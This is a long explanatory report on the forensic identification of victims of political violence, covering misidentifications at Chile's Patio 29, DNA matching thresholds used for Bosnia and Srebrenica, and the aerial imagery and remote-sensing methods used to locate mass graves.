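Cuevas (2006) recalls in *Errores en identificación fueron confirmados por expertos externos a Glasgow* that the Granada reviewers found serious faults in the SML's methods and files in October 2002. The SML closed the unit. Sergio Muñoz, the judge who took over the case in 2003, ordered DNA tests on all 96 bodies after a trial case in 2004 showed why they were necessary. In that case, anthropologists found one skeleton generally compatible with the man whose name it had been given, but DNA then excluded him.

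Nobody told the families in Paine about the order. In early 2005 a cemetery administrator called Lazo to her brother's grave, where she found the marble lid smashed and the coffin gone.

The SML announced the results on 19 April 2006. They were as follows, according to the Cámara de Diputados:

| Result | Bodies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 48 | The DNA differed from that of the maternal relatives, so the name was wrong |
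| Not excluded | 37 | The DNA was compatible, but also fitted other victims |
| Inconclusive | 4 | The test could neither support nor reject the name |
| Not compared | 7 | The SML had no relative's sample to compare |

Mitochondrial DNA can rule out a name much more easily than it can confirm one, because unrelated families often share a profile. Carmona therefore warned in *El enigma de los restos del Patio 29* (2006) that the remaining identifications were also uncertain. According to Undark, further analysis has raised the number of wrong names from 48 to 59.

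At the meeting in April, officials read the 48 names aloud. Lazo heard her brother's among them.

Replacing the wrong names took longer. In August 2012 a judge confirmed that the SML and the University of North Texas had identified 51 bodies from the plot, according to IPS's *Families of ‘Disappeared’ and Forensic Institute on Good Terms Again* (2012). If that was the full total, 75 of the 126 bodies still had no confirmed name. The same article gives the number of misidentified bodies as 96, but that appears to be the total number of original identifications, including the correct ones.

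### Why the wrong men seemed to fit

Most of the skeletons belonged to men between 25 and 40. To see what that does to a comparison, take 100 missing men and a skeleton that belongs to one of them. Sex rules out nobody. Suppose that the skeleton's estimated age range fits 60% of the men, and that its height, with some allowance for relatives' memories, fits half. If age and height are unrelated, the number of candidates left is

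100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

An examiner who finds that the skeleton agrees with Rodolfo Lazo on all three points still has 29 other men who agree just as well. A dental feature that one man in five shares would reduce those 29 to about six. Even then, the chance that the skeleton is Rodolfo's would be only about one in seven. (The percentages are invented for the example.)

The church's human rights office knew of 179 men who had disappeared in the Santiago region while the plot was in use. Pairing each man with each of the 126 skeletons gives 22,554 possible matches, of which at most 126 can be right. A method that accepted 1% of the wrong pairs would produce about 224 false matches, more than the maximum number of true ones.

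Nobody knew how often the SML's methods matched a body to the wrong person. Luis Ravanal, a former SML examiner, told the inquiry that the reports he had seen gave the court no margin of error. Few dental records existed, and the information about the missing men came mainly from interviews with relatives, who might not know about a filling or might misremember a height by several centimetres.

Closeness to the families may have added to the errors. Luis Cabo-Perez, a forensic anthropologist at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania, told Undark that an examiner who has just met desperate parents will want the next skeleton to be their child. Reveco has said of the families, "We were at their service." This explanation is plausible but cannot be the whole one, because the superimpositions made in Glasgow, far from any relatives, agreed no better with the DNA results. Reveco now blames inexperience,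 wrong information and outdated methods.

The right man might also not be on the list at all. Pereira told the inquiry that many of the dead in Patio 29 were people whom soldiers had caught out after curfew, not known activists. And some of the missing men had never been there. Court investigations indicated that soldiers had shot 24 prisoners from the presidential palace at an army site outside Santiago, yet the SML had identified eleven bodies from the cemetery as men from that group.

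### What this means for software that proposes matches

A program that ranks missing people by how well they fit a skeleton would have to use the same vague records. It could still help investigators decide which families to test first, but someone might mistake the top-ranked name for an identification.

The program's developers would need to state how often the name it gives is wrong. They could measure this on skeletons already identified by DNA, as long as the people in the test group are as similar to one another as those in the real group. A program that does well with men and women of all ages might do badly with 179 young men. The test should also include skeletons of people who are not on the list, to find out whether the program can report that nobody on it matches.

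Confirming an identification requires a different kind of evidence. The specialist in China agreed with González, but he used the same technique, so his agreement could not reveal a fault in it. Two programs given the same faulty interview cards could likewise produce the same wrong match. Nuclear DNA, a good fingerprint or a court's reconstruction of where a group of prisoners died would be a much better check.

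Mistakes will still happen, so someone other than the original examiners needs the power to reopen a case. That person needs access to the samples, a record of the evidence behind each name, and any results that contradict that identification. The judge in Santiago could have ordered new tests in 1996 if he had received the Glasgow results. Families also need to hear about any doubt before anyone opens a grave.

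### The SML after 2006

The congressional inquiry found that the SML's errors had given families a legitimate reason to distrust it. *Comisión Parlamentaria “Patio 29” no se puso de acuerdo en responsabilidades políticas* (Meneses, 2006) reported that all the inquiry's members blamed the service but disagreed over whether former ministers shared the responsibility.

Lazo learned more about Rodolfo in 2007. After an army colonel, Andrés Magaña, confessed to directing the killings, investigators searched a ravine near Lake Rapel, southwest of Paine. They found bone fragments that the army had left behind when it dug up the bodies in 1978. A laboratory in Austria matched fragments to eleven men, including Lazo's other brother and an uncle. Her mother had been right about Rodolfo's coffin, and the killers' testimony suggests that he died at the ravine too, although investigators found none of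 his remains there.

More errors have since been found in La Serena, in northern Chile, where the SML used the same techniques to identify 18 bodies in 1998. After a former soldier's testimony cast doubt on one identification, DNA tests showed that the grave held bones from two people, neither related to the family. Another grave held bones from four people.

The SML now has DNA methods it lacked in the 1990s, but distrust limits its use of them. Its director, Marisol Prado, told Undark that families insist on foreign laboratories for nearly 300 unidentified sets of remains. Those laboratories are often very slow.

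## Bosnia: identification by DNA on a large scale

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995 and left about 31,000 missing. The worst massacre came in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces took the eastern town of Srebrenica and murdered more than 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP), an independent body founded in 1996, has done most of the DNA testing. According to ICMP's *Stocktaking Report*, updated to June 2026, the authorities have accounted for just over 23,500 of the missing, or 75%. Primorac, Anđelinović and colleagues write in *Identification of skeletal remains in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2024) that no other country has matched that share after a war.

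### Sweaters, shoes and height

Until 2001 most identifications depended on relatives recognizing a sweater, a jacket or some other belonging. Investigators closed about 8,000 cases by this and other traditional methods.

A hospital team in Split, Croatia, tried to do such work carefully, accepting a name only if at least two kinds of evidence agreed. It identified 35 of 59 victims from mass graves near Kupres, in western Bosnia. Height contributed to 32 identifications and clothes or shoes to 30, but teeth to only 14 and documents to six. The team was relying mostly on features that many men share, which was also the weakness at Patio 29. The other 24 people were still unidentified when the same hospital tried DNA. It identified three of the Kupres dead this way, in one of the first such tests on a mass grave anywhere.

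Identifying the victims of Srebrenica was much harder. Thousands of men from one district had disappeared within days, so many of them were alike in age and build. Investigators had little medical information about them. The perpetrators had also gone back to the graves with heavy machinery and torn the bodies apart, so a man's jacket and his legs could end up in different places.

### Comparing every bone with every family

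In the 1990s, EAAF had to guess whose skeleton a laboratory would be testing before the test could be done, but at Srebrenica there was often nothing to base a guess on.

Thomas Parsons, who became ICMP's head of forensic science in 2006, describes in *DNA-Led Human Identification* how ICMP solved this problem. In 1999 most laboratories that worked on old bone read mitochondrial DNA, which survives well because each cell has thousands of copies. But, as at Patio 29, each profile would have matched too many of the missing, so ICMP's laboratories found a way to get nuclear DNA out of most bones. ICMP then asked relatives all over the country for blood and, with outside help, wrote a program that compares the profile of each bone with those of all the families. In November 2001 the program produced its first match, for a teenage boy killed at Srebrenica. By the end of 2002 ICMP had made nearly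 1,000 identifications.

For the whole of the former Yugoslavia, *Forensic DNA databases in Western Balkan region* gives a total of 15,955 by about 2011. For Srebrenica alone, Detektor's *Karadzic doubt in the lists of the killed ones* (2012) reports 6,606 identifications by that March, and Detektor's *More than 6767 Srebrenica residents identified* (2013) gives the count in its title for July of the following year. Together with ICMP's latest figures, these allow a rough comparison of yearly rates:

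| Group | Period | Identified | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, without DNA | 1992 to 2001 | about 8,000 | about 900 |
| Bosnia, by DNA | November 2001 to June 2026 | 15,716 | about 640 |
| Former Yugoslavia, by DNA | November 2001 to about 2011 | 15,955 | about 1,700 |
| Srebrenica, by DNA | November 2001 to March 2012 | 6,606 | about 640 |
| Srebrenica | March 2012 to July 2013 | 161 | about 125 |
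| Srebrenica | July 2013 to June 2026 | 256 | about 20 |

ICMP says DNA led to an exponential rise in identifications. The long-term average for Bosnia does not show this rise, because people had already recognised many of the bodies that were easier to identify, and the DNA program did most of its work in its first ten years. The program's main achievement was identifying people whom nobody could have recognised. ICMP's figures do not show how many of the 8,000 early identifications came from Srebrenica.

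The work slowed after 2012 because investigators found few new graves, not because of delays in the laboratory. By July 2013 ICMP had found the DNA profiles of 7,001 different people in the Srebrenica graves. Thirteen years later, the number of identified victims is 7,023.

### From a bone to a profile

Dense bone protects DNA better, so the choice of bone affects the chance of obtaining DNA. Primorac and colleagues tabulate tests done between 2000 and 2004 on remains from Croatia, southern Bosnia and elsewhere. Laboratories obtained DNA from 92% of 219 thigh bones and 90% of 86 teeth, but from only 69% of 13 skulls and neither of two ribs.

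Technicians clean the sample and grind it to powder. They dissolve the mineral with a chemical that binds calcium, break down the proteins and separate the DNA from whatever has seeped in from the soil. Very little DNA is left, so they use a reaction called PCR to make many copies of the stretches they want to read. These stretches, called short tandem repeats (STRs), make up a DNA profile. In 2013 ICMP read 15 of them, plus a marker for sex.

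Parsons described ICMP's precautions against bias when he testified at the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2013). Before a bone reached the laboratory, staff replaced its case number with a random barcode, so the analysts could not know which grave or region it came from, or whether the victim was likely to be a Serb, a Croat or a Bosniak. Each bone passed through two laboratories, one in Sarajevo, in the mainly Bosniak and Croat half of the country (the Federation), and the other in Banja Luka, in the Serb-majority half (Republika Srpska).

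### How strong a match has to be

The laboratory has to decide how large a likelihood ratio is enough. Budowle, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, set out the rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds, before any DNA test, that a bone belongs to one particular missing person. If 8,000 people are missing and nothing favours any of them, the probability is 1 in 8,000, or odds of 1 to 7,999. The posterior odds also take the DNA into account. ICMP reports a match only if the posterior probability is at least 99.95%. In odds, that is 0.9995/0.0005, or 1,999 to 1. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at least

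1,999 × 7,999 = 15,990,001

or about 16 million. A ratio of one million sounds overwhelming, but it would give a probability of only 99.2%, so about one such match in 126 would be wrong.

The threshold has to be high because, as at Patio 29, wrong pairs far outnumber right ones. ICMP has received 54,646 samples from human remains and has usable profiles from the relatives of 24,663 missing people, which makes about 1.3 billion possible pairs. Accepting every pair with a ratio above 1,000 could produce over a million false matches.

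Most real matches are far above the threshold. In one match that Parsons showed the judges, ICMP had samples from a missing man's wife, son and mother, and the likelihood ratio was 3.84 trillion. Half of the son's DNA came from the wife, so the laboratory could use her sample to tell which half came from his father.

A simplified example shows how much depends on who gives blood. Suppose the laboratory can read all 15 points, each variant has a frequency of 10% in the population, and each person carries two different variants at every point. The probability that an unrelated person has a given pair of variants at any one point is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02.

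If both parents have given samples and have four different variants between them, their son has that pair with probability 1/4. The ratio at each point is 0.25/0.02, or 12.5. If only the mother has given a sample, the son has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the variant he shares with her, but the other could be anyone's and has a probability of 0.1. The ratio falls to 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. By the same reasoning, a wife and son together give a ratio of 5. Multiplying over 15 points gives these results:

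| Relatives who gave samples | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability with 8,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents | 28 quadrillion | over 99.9999999% |
| Wife and son | 31 billion | 99.99997% |
| One parent | 930,000 | 99.1% |
| One brother | about 3,600 | 31% |

(The brother in the last row shares both variants with the missing man at four points, one at seven and none at four, which is about average.)

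A sample from one parent or one brother is therefore not enough. The son's sample without the wife's would also give only 930,000. In each of these cases, ICMP could not issue a report until another relative came forward. ICMP's *Review of Unidentified Remains in BiH Mortuaries* likewise reports that samples from three close relatives usually settle a case.

The prior odds matter most when the match is weak. Suppose a witness says that a man lies in a grave that holds 50 people. If investigators use 50 instead of 8,000, the probability based on a match with one parent rises from 99.1% to 99.995% and passes the test, although the DNA evidence is the same. Budowle and colleagues warn that this gives investigators an incentive to choose the smaller number, which is justified only if the witness cannot be mistaken. They recommend starting from the total number of missing people and reducing it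 as people are identified. ICMP used 7,000 for Srebrenica and 4,500 for another region, and Parsons pointed out that the difference hardly matters when the likelihood ratio is in the trillions.

DNA matching cannot distinguish between two missing brothers if only their parents have given blood, even when the ratio is very high. In such cases ICMP issued the report in both names, joined by "or". Samples from the wife and child of one brother can show which of the two it is.

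### Reading bone that has decayed further

Old bones often yield only some of the 15 points. In the example above, seven are enough if both parents have given samples, but eleven are needed if the samples come from a wife and son. Degraded bone is therefore a bigger problem when samples from relatives are missing, and both problems become more common with time.

DNA can still identify old remains, and water, heat and soil can damage it more than a few extra decades do. *Identification of human remains from the Second World War mass graves* reports on ten skeletons from Ljubuški, in Herzegovina, that had been in the ground for about seventy years. Standard STR testing gave usable profiles for nine, and six matched living relatives.

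In badly decayed bone, the DNA has broken into pieces that may be shorter than the stretches an STR test needs. Much shorter pieces are enough to test single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA differs by one letter. But most SNPs come in only two forms, so each gives little evidence of kinship. Suppose both forms are equally common and one parent has given a sample. At three SNPs in four, on average, the result is equally likely for a true child and an unrelated person. At the fourth, parent and child both carry two copies of the same form, and the likelihood ratio doubles. It takes 24 doublings to pass 16 million, so a laboratory would need about 96 independent SNPs. That is many more than the 15 points used with STRs, but sequencing machines can read hundreds at once. With enough SNPs, a single parent's sample could support an identification that the STRs in the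 example could not.

A microhaplotype is a group of SNPs close together on a short stretch of DNA. It has more than two variants, so it is more informative than a single SNP. *Molecular Identification of the Italian Soldiers* describes a 2025 study that used microhaplotypes together with STRs on remains from a Second World War grave at Ossero. The researchers took 27 as the number of victims and required 99.9% certainty, so by the formula above a ratio of about 26,000 was enough. Identifying the members of a small, known group is much easier than identifying the victims of Srebrenica.

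Newer sequencing may also distinguish between brothers. ICMP's *The Extraordinary Promise Of Next Generation DNA Sequencing* mentions work on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons almost unchanged, at a resolution fine enough to find the rare differences between closely related men. This would help only if the laboratory knew which brother had which difference, for instance from his son's DNA.

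In *Ultimately for the families*, an article by QIAGEN, which sells DNA testing equipment, Parsons names the cost of each test as one of the main problems for large programs and expects the new methods to help. They might make it possible to name some of the dead whose remains are still unidentified in Bosnia's mortuaries.

### One body in several graves

In July 1995 the killers buried the dead of Srebrenica in very large pits. Some months later they dug up the bodies with heavy machines, loaded them onto trucks and buried them again around eastern Bosnia. The bodies had begun to decay by then, so the machines pulled them apart and mixed them together. Aerial photographs helped investigators find the graves. By 2013 investigators had linked five large primary graves to 39 large secondary ones.

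DNA testing therefore has to both identify people and link the separated parts of their bodies. When an excavation turns up the lower half of a body, for example, an anthropologist takes a sample from the thigh bone, the program finds the family, and ICMP records this first match as the "main case". Months or years later, another grave may yield the upper half. A second test finds the same profile, and ICMP issues a "reassociation" under the same number. Anthropologists reduce the number of tests by fitting together bones that clearly belong to one person, but they cannot do this across graves. ICMP has received about three and a half samples from remains for every person it has identified in Bosnia, though not all of them led to a match.

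A DNA match strictly covers only the piece of bone that the laboratory tested. At Mladić's trial, a judge asked about a photograph of several bones that a pathologist had submitted as one case, and how ICMP knew they came from one person. Parsons answered that ICMP had tested only one of the bones and relied on the pathologist for the rest. He called the submission unusual. Bones from different people can be wrongly grouped as one person's even when the likelihood ratio for the tested bone is in the trillions.

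Sometimes investigators recover very little of a body. Slobodna Bosna's *TEŠKO DO IDENTIFIKACIJE* (July 2026) described the cases of several victims, including Kadrija Musić, Suljo Bećirević and Velid Ibrahimović. Their remains came from five mass graves, and investigators found only one or two bones at a time. Emza Fazlić, spokeswoman for the state's Missing Persons Institute, said that some bodies had passed through a third, fourth or even fifth grave. Bosnia's mortuaries then held 469 cases of incomplete bodies.

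When only one or two bones have been identified, the family must decide whether to bury them now or wait in case more are found. Fazlić said the Institute fully understands those who refuse burial, but that refusal is no longer the rule. Relatives are growing old, and nobody can promise them that a search will find the rest. During a review of the mortuaries that finished in 2018, the Institute established 121 new identities and, in 968 cases, matched remains to people who had already been buried, whose families then had to be told that there was more to bury.

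Waiting also harms families. Nura Begović's brother, Adil Suljić, was killed at Srebrenica, and she buried him in 2019. She told Augustinović, in *Šta koči identifikaciju nestalih u BiH?*, that his remains were identified more than ten years after they were exhumed. Their mother had died in the meantime.

Some bones were crushed or lost on the way between the graves. That loss is physical, and no laboratory can undo it.

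### Why 7,588 people were still missing in August 2026

At a press conference, the Missing Persons Institute put the number of missing people at 7,588, according to Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Searches for 7, 588 Missing Persons* (2026). Augustinović had reported about 7,580 a year earlier, so the total has hardly changed.

A shortage of family samples only partly explains why people are still missing. ICMP has usable family samples for 24,663 missing people and has matched 15,716 individuals, which leaves nearly 9,000 whose relatives have given blood but who have not been matched. This figure is higher than the official number of missing because the two lists do not coincide exactly. Some of these families need to give more samples, but in most cases the laboratory seems not to have the missing person's bones.

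The regional figures in ICMP's report fit this explanation:

| Region of disappearance | Reported missing | Identified | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica, 1995 | 7,757 | 7,023 | 91% |
| Krajina (north-west) | 6,582 | 5,198 | 79% |
| Sarajevo | 2,260 | 1,707 | 76% |
| Lower Podrinje (east) | 4,080 | 2,657 | 65% |
| Upper Podrinje (east) | 3,726 | 2,201 | 59% |

The same laboratories served all five. The two Podrinje regions, along the river Drina, account for nearly 3,000 of those still missing, about four times as many as Srebrenica. Better DNA methods would not reduce that number unless someone found the graves.

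Šimun Novaković, one of the Institute's directors, says that many potential witnesses have died and that new information is now rare. Others are alive but have not said what they know. Zekija Avdibegović, who is looking for her husband, her son and seven other relatives, told the BBC (*Blood tests help Bosnian families find closure after war*) that "knowing someone knows where their bodies are troubles me."

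The Institute can now pay for information, and witnesses can remain anonymous. The fund is worth about 600,000 convertible marks, or roughly 300,000 euros, according to Sarajevo Times' *Fazlic* (2026). The money comes from six rulings by Bosnia's former Human Rights Chamber against the two halves of the country. That court closed at the end of 2003, yet the Institute obtained the last permits to spend the money only in October 2026. The delay was political, since the obstacle was permission. If the reward brings in good information, it will suggest that the authorities could have bought some of it much earlier, while more witnesses were alive.

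Moving thousands of bodies took excavators, trucks, fuel and drivers, and armies usually keep records of their use. It is unclear how many of these records survive or who holds them, so we can't reliably estimate how many people they would help to find.

There is better evidence that investigators have lost time because information was spread among agencies. ICMP's *More Bodies Found as a Result of Sensible Cooperation Among Agencies* describes a mass grave at Hozića kamen, near Prijedor in the north-west. A working group found the grave after prosecutors, police, the Institute, a Republika Srpska centre that also looks for the missing, and several international bodies pooled their information.

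Hasan, Ferida and Sena Klapuh fled Bosnia in 1992 and were murdered near a power station in Montenegro that July. According to Federalna's *ICMP* (2026), the two countries' authorities exhumed remains in Nikšić, Montenegro, in June 2025, and DNA identified the two women. A second exhumation at the cemetery there, in April 2026, recovered a man's remains, and by July DNA had confirmed that he was Hasan. Identifying him took about three months once his remains were exhumed, nearly 34 years after the murders. ICMP credits cooperation between the governments. It is unclear when officials first knew where the family was buried, and therefore how much of the wait was avoidable.

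**Early misidentifications.** Matthew Holliday, ICMP's program director for Europe, told the BBC that most of the 8,000 identifications made without DNA were right, but that such methods can be wrong in 15 to 20% of cases. At that rate, 1,200 to 1,600 people would have been misidentified. People buried under the wrong names may still be on the list of the missing, and could make up as much as a fifth of it. The true share is probably lower, because some families may have received each other's dead, in which case neither man is on the list.

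Only blood samples from the families can settle this, and Detektor's *Bosnian mortuaries hold 2000 unidentified war remains* (2018) reported that officials were already asking for them. In November 2026 the Institute announced another attempt, according to Oslobođenje's *Institut za nestale osobe BiH pokrenuo novu reviziju posmrtnih ostataka* (2026). Fazlić assured families that nobody would be left without the remains of their loved ones. That is hard to guarantee, because if a test shows that a grave holds a stranger, the family may have to give up those remains before anyone finds their own relative, as happened in Chile. A representative of families in Bugojno, central Bosnia, has asked for psychologists to help with the visits.

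The delay was technical at first, because nobody in Bosnia could test bones on this scale before 2001. The remaining delay depends on whether families who believe they have finished mourning are willing to start again.

**Remains in mortuaries.** The mortuaries held 2,145 unidentified cases in October 2026, according to Oslobođenje's *Institut za nestale osobe BiH dobio novac* (2026), down from 3,279 at the end of 2012. These cases can't simply be subtracted from the list of the missing, because a case does not necessarily correspond to one missing person. When experts began to go through the mortuaries in 2013, they found an average of 2.2 sets of skeletal remains in each body bag. They immediately had to change the status of 43% of the cases, and 10% had apparently never had a DNA sample taken. About another tenth seemed to date from the Second World War or to come from old cemeteries.

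ICMP estimated that 40 to 50% of the cases had a DNA profile that matched no family. The victim may have no living relatives, too few relatives may have given blood, or the family may have buried the wrong person. Other cases already have a match, but the family has not come to make the formal identification or has not agreed to a burial.

A new review of all twelve mortuaries is under way. The previous review established 121 new identities from more than 3,000 cases, so this one is unlikely to establish thousands. Even if every remaining case came from a different missing person, over 5,400 missing people would still be outside the mortuaries.

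Families' associations complain of poor funding and weak political support, and told Augustinović that they fear losing foreign help. Semina Alekić, who heads a coordinating body for these associations, says in Faktor's *Zakon o nestalima bez potpune implementacije* that the authorities have carried out only the part of the missing persons law that set up the Institute.

The Institute is a state body in a country where much of the power lies with Republika Srpska and the Federation, and the search has long been caught up in their quarrels. The grave near Prijedor suggests that cooperation between them produces results. It is much harder to show how many graves investigators missed because of disputes over who should run the Institute or how much money it should get. Its lack of equipment is easier to show, since in August 2026 it was still waiting for ground-penetrating radar and drones,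 and was talking to Serbia's missing persons agency about trying out its radar. More money would help, but it remains unclear whether the shortage is political.

Defendants at the tribunal challenged the DNA evidence. Radovan Karadžić, the wartime president of Republika Srpska, suggested that some people counted as victims were still alive and that their amputated limbs had ended up in the graves. He could have proved this by producing one such person. Parsons called the suggestion extremely unlikely.

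His expert, Dušan Dunjić, made a more serious argument. According to Detektor's *Subsequent burials* (2013), he accepted that DNA had identified parts of the same people in different graves, but said that these people had died well before July 1995 and decayed on the ground before burial. A DNA profile cannot date a death, so the test alone does not refute him. The excavations provide much stronger evidence against his claim. From one secondary grave with an estimated 203 bodies, ICMP's archaeologists recovered blindfolds and ligatures, which suggest that the dead were prisoners rather than men killed in earlier fighting. The tribunal later convicted both Karadžić and Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica.

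Denial probably makes it harder for people to speak. A truck driver who says where he took the bodies contradicts what many of his neighbours believe, and may implicate himself. But the effect of denial on the number still missing is difficult to measure. ICMP finds almost the same identification rate for people reported missing in the Federation (75%) and in Republika Srpska (76%), which gives no sign that the DNA program has neglected the dead of one side. These rates don't show who is withholding information about the remaining graves.

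### Radar, drones and AI

The Institute hopes new tools can make up for some of the witnesses it has lost. Novaković said in August that it expects to buy ground-penetrating radar and drones and to use software that can detect disturbed ground. He suggested the software might also detect human remains, which radar normally cannot do. By October the Institute had signed an agreement with Norwegian People's Aid for two search-dog teams. It also plans to use AI to go through the many documents in its central records.

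Novaković said of the new methods, "We today cannot say if that method will be successful". The radar will need testing on Bosnian terrain, and someone still has to decide where to survey.

The AI review could help if two old statements mention the same quarry under different names, or if a witness in 1996 described a road that nobody connected with a later report. Investigators could check such a lead in the field. But the review will cover only what the Institute already has, so it will miss information held only in another agency's files or known only to a driver who never gave a statement.

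## Seeing graves from above: Srebrenica and the experiments with test burials

In the 1990s, aerial images supplied by the United States led investigators to many of the Srebrenica graves. Bosnia's Missing Persons Institute wants drones and image software that would build on this method in the same hills. Srebrenica is still the best evidence that people can find hidden graves from the air, but conditions there were unusually good, and experiments with test burials have given more modest results.

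### Fresh earth at Nova Kasaba

American reconnaissance images taken on 13 July 1995, two days after Srebrenica fell, showed crowds of prisoners on a football field at Nova Kasaba and in a meadow at Sandići. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, presented images from the State Department and the CIA to the Security Council on 10 August. She also presented witness accounts. The Independent describes one pair of photographs of the same field, first with the ground intact and then after someone had dug and refilled a hole of about 100 square yards. The Council responded with Resolution 1010, which demanded that the Bosnian Serbs give the UN access.

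Jean-René Ruez, who led the tribunal's investigation, explained the Nova Kasaba images when he testified at the ICTY (2006). The image of 13 July showed undisturbed meadow, and the image of 27 July showed patches of fresh earth in the same places, so somebody had dug there between those dates. For some of the patches, the prosecutors had no witness to any killing. In June 1996 Ruez's team dug a trial hole in the middle of one patch and found six bodies just below the surface. At least two of the dead had their wrists bound.

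The images showed turned soil, but they could not show what was under it or how many people were buried there. *Srebrenica Photos Show Alleged Mass Burial Sites*, in The Moscow Times, reported that Albright's photographs might depict graves with as many as 2,700 bodies. Ruez recalled that the exhumations around Nova Kasaba found fewer than 100 bodies, though the American figure may have covered other places too.

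### From a survivor's memory to a pit in a field

At Orahovac, near Zvornik, the investigators needed both witnesses and images. Four survivors said that soldiers had held them in a school with a gym, driven them a short way by truck and shot at them in a meadow. Survivors also remembered a railway line. A teacher who had fled to Tuzla said that only one school west of Zvornik had a gym. Once the team found a map that showed the railway, it could use the school and the railway to mark out a small area and ask the US embassy for images of it.

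The images of 5 and 27 July showed disturbed soil in two places about 800 metres from the school. On the ground, the team found human bones, shell casings and knotted strips of cloth. Ruez doubted that the team would have found the two meadows without the images. The images would also have been much less useful without the survivors, because the graves and killing sites around Srebrenica were spread over about 70 by 40 kilometres.

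Witnesses alone were enough to locate the grave in the Cerska valley. They directed investigators to a slope beside a dirt road, where the investigators pushed a thin metal bar into the soil, pulled it out and sniffed the end for decay. They then dug three small holes along 25 metres and found human remains in each. The American images arrived later and confirmed the length of the grave.

At Kozluk, the images existed long before investigators used them on the ground. Former neighbours had told a refugee in Germany about the killings by telephone and named a gravel pit. The images that Ruez requested showed that the soil there had been disturbed between 5 and 17 July 1995. On the next day of his testimony, he told the ICTY that his team went to the pit only in June 1998, after broken glass and bottle labels from a factory in Kozluk had turned up in a secondary grave.

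Later images recorded the removal of the bodies. Pictures from 7 and 27 September showed changes at several of the original graves, including a new trench at Branjevo farm, and a picture from 30 October showed a front loader working at Glogova. But the first images of the grave at Petkovci dam did not show that it had been emptied. The archaeologist Richard Wright established that it had been when he reached the bottom of the pit in 1998. When investigators then compared the September images, they could see only a slight difference, mainly a pile of rocks.

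The search for the secondary graves began with four disturbed places at Zeleni Jadar, south of Srebrenica. Ruez asked for a survey of that area, and the images showed six. The US government then continued the search on its own initiative and sent images of four suspected graves at Liplje, about seven along the Hodžići road and twelve in the Čančari valley. Ruez's team dug at many of these places and found human remains.

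These cases are probably the closest anyone has come to finding unknown graves without a tip, because no witness had pointed to the spots. But the analysts knew roughly when the bodies had been moved from the original graves and could assume that trucks had not taken them far. The United States did not explain how it chose the places, so it may also have had other intelligence. Witnesses had mentioned only scattered murders in the area around Konjević Polje, but images that arrived in 1997 led the team to two graves there. It later fully exhumed one, and the other held a single body.

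Other searches offer weaker evidence. *Exploring non-invasive approaches to assist in the detection of clandestine human burials* (Blau, Sterenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams in Iraq used aerial and satellite images after the fall of Saddam Hussein. Those teams started from a database of reported sites, which at one stage held more than 270, so they were mostly checking tips. In eastern Bosnia in 2005, scientists combined commercial satellite images, maps and measurements of the soil's electrical resistance. They excavated one grave, and its dimensions matched the survey exactly, but it is unclear what had led them to that spot. The project then ran out of money.

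### Who controlled the images

The tribunal had no satellites or aircraft of its own. The United States supplied the images in confidence under the tribunal's Rule 70 and decided which of them the prosecutors could use in court. The "disturbed earth" labels recorded American conclusions. The prosecutor, Peter McCloskey, told the judges that he mostly did not know how the United States had obtained the images. The United States had asked him to call them "aerial images", without saying whether they came from satellites.

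Defence lawyers objected that someone had erased dates from the images. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a guide to how international courts have treated such evidence, the judges held that a court may still consider an image with such gaps but may give it less weight. They relied on the images because experts and investigators had corroborated them. That seems right for the graves, because excavation could test the American conclusion without anyone knowing how the camera worked.

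Secrecy mattered more for the timing. American cameras recorded the removal of the bodies in September 1995, but Ruez's team did not ask for the pictures until its 1996 exhumations showed that bodies were missing. If American analysts noticed the digging at the time, the delay was political, because the tribunal could have had the pictures about a year earlier. But the analysts may not have looked at those places until the tribunal asked.

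Publishing the images may also have done harm. Bosnian Serb forces began digging up the graves within weeks of Albright's briefing. In its 2001 judgment on General Radislav Krstić, the ICTY concluded that growing international scrutiny had undoubtedly prompted the reburials. The Srebrenica Memorial Center's *Mass graves* links them directly to the public discovery of the original graves. The photographs were only part of that scrutiny, because foreign media had been reporting on the missing men since mid-July. But announcing the location of a grave that nobody can guard risks prompting the killers to move the bodies. The tribunal exhumed 14 original graves between 1996 and 2000, and perpetrators had already removed bodies from eight of them.

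### What a grave changes

According to Blau and colleagues, no technique can yet establish that a grave contains a body. Investigators therefore look for changes that digging and decay cause in the ground.

The most obvious change is in colour. Digging brings up subsoil and destroys the plants. Living plants absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so analysts often combine the two in a vegetation index:

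(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

To use round numbers for illustration, grass that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an index of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, while bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% has an index of 0.20. A multispectral camera records a few such bands of light, while a hyperspectral camera records many narrow ones. The narrow bands let it pick up smaller differences, such as those between plants on ordinary soil and plants on soil enriched by a decaying body.

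Bare soil is easy to see in the first weeks but less so as plants return, and a forest canopy can hide it from the start. The enriched soil may remain distinctive for longer, but a deep burial affects the surface less than a shallow one. The Iraqi desert had few plants that could indicate a grave, and Blau and colleagues report that weather and shifting ground had made many graves from the 1980s almost invisible.

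Lidar measures the height of the ground by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by half that time, so a hollow 5 centimetres deep delays the pulse by a third of a billionth of a second. Hollows form over graves because loose soil settles and bodies decay, and a large pit usually sinks more than a small one. Some pulses reach the ground through gaps between the leaves, so software can remove the trees from the data and model the bare ground. The method works much less well once a farmer has ploughed the field or rain has washed soil into the hollow.

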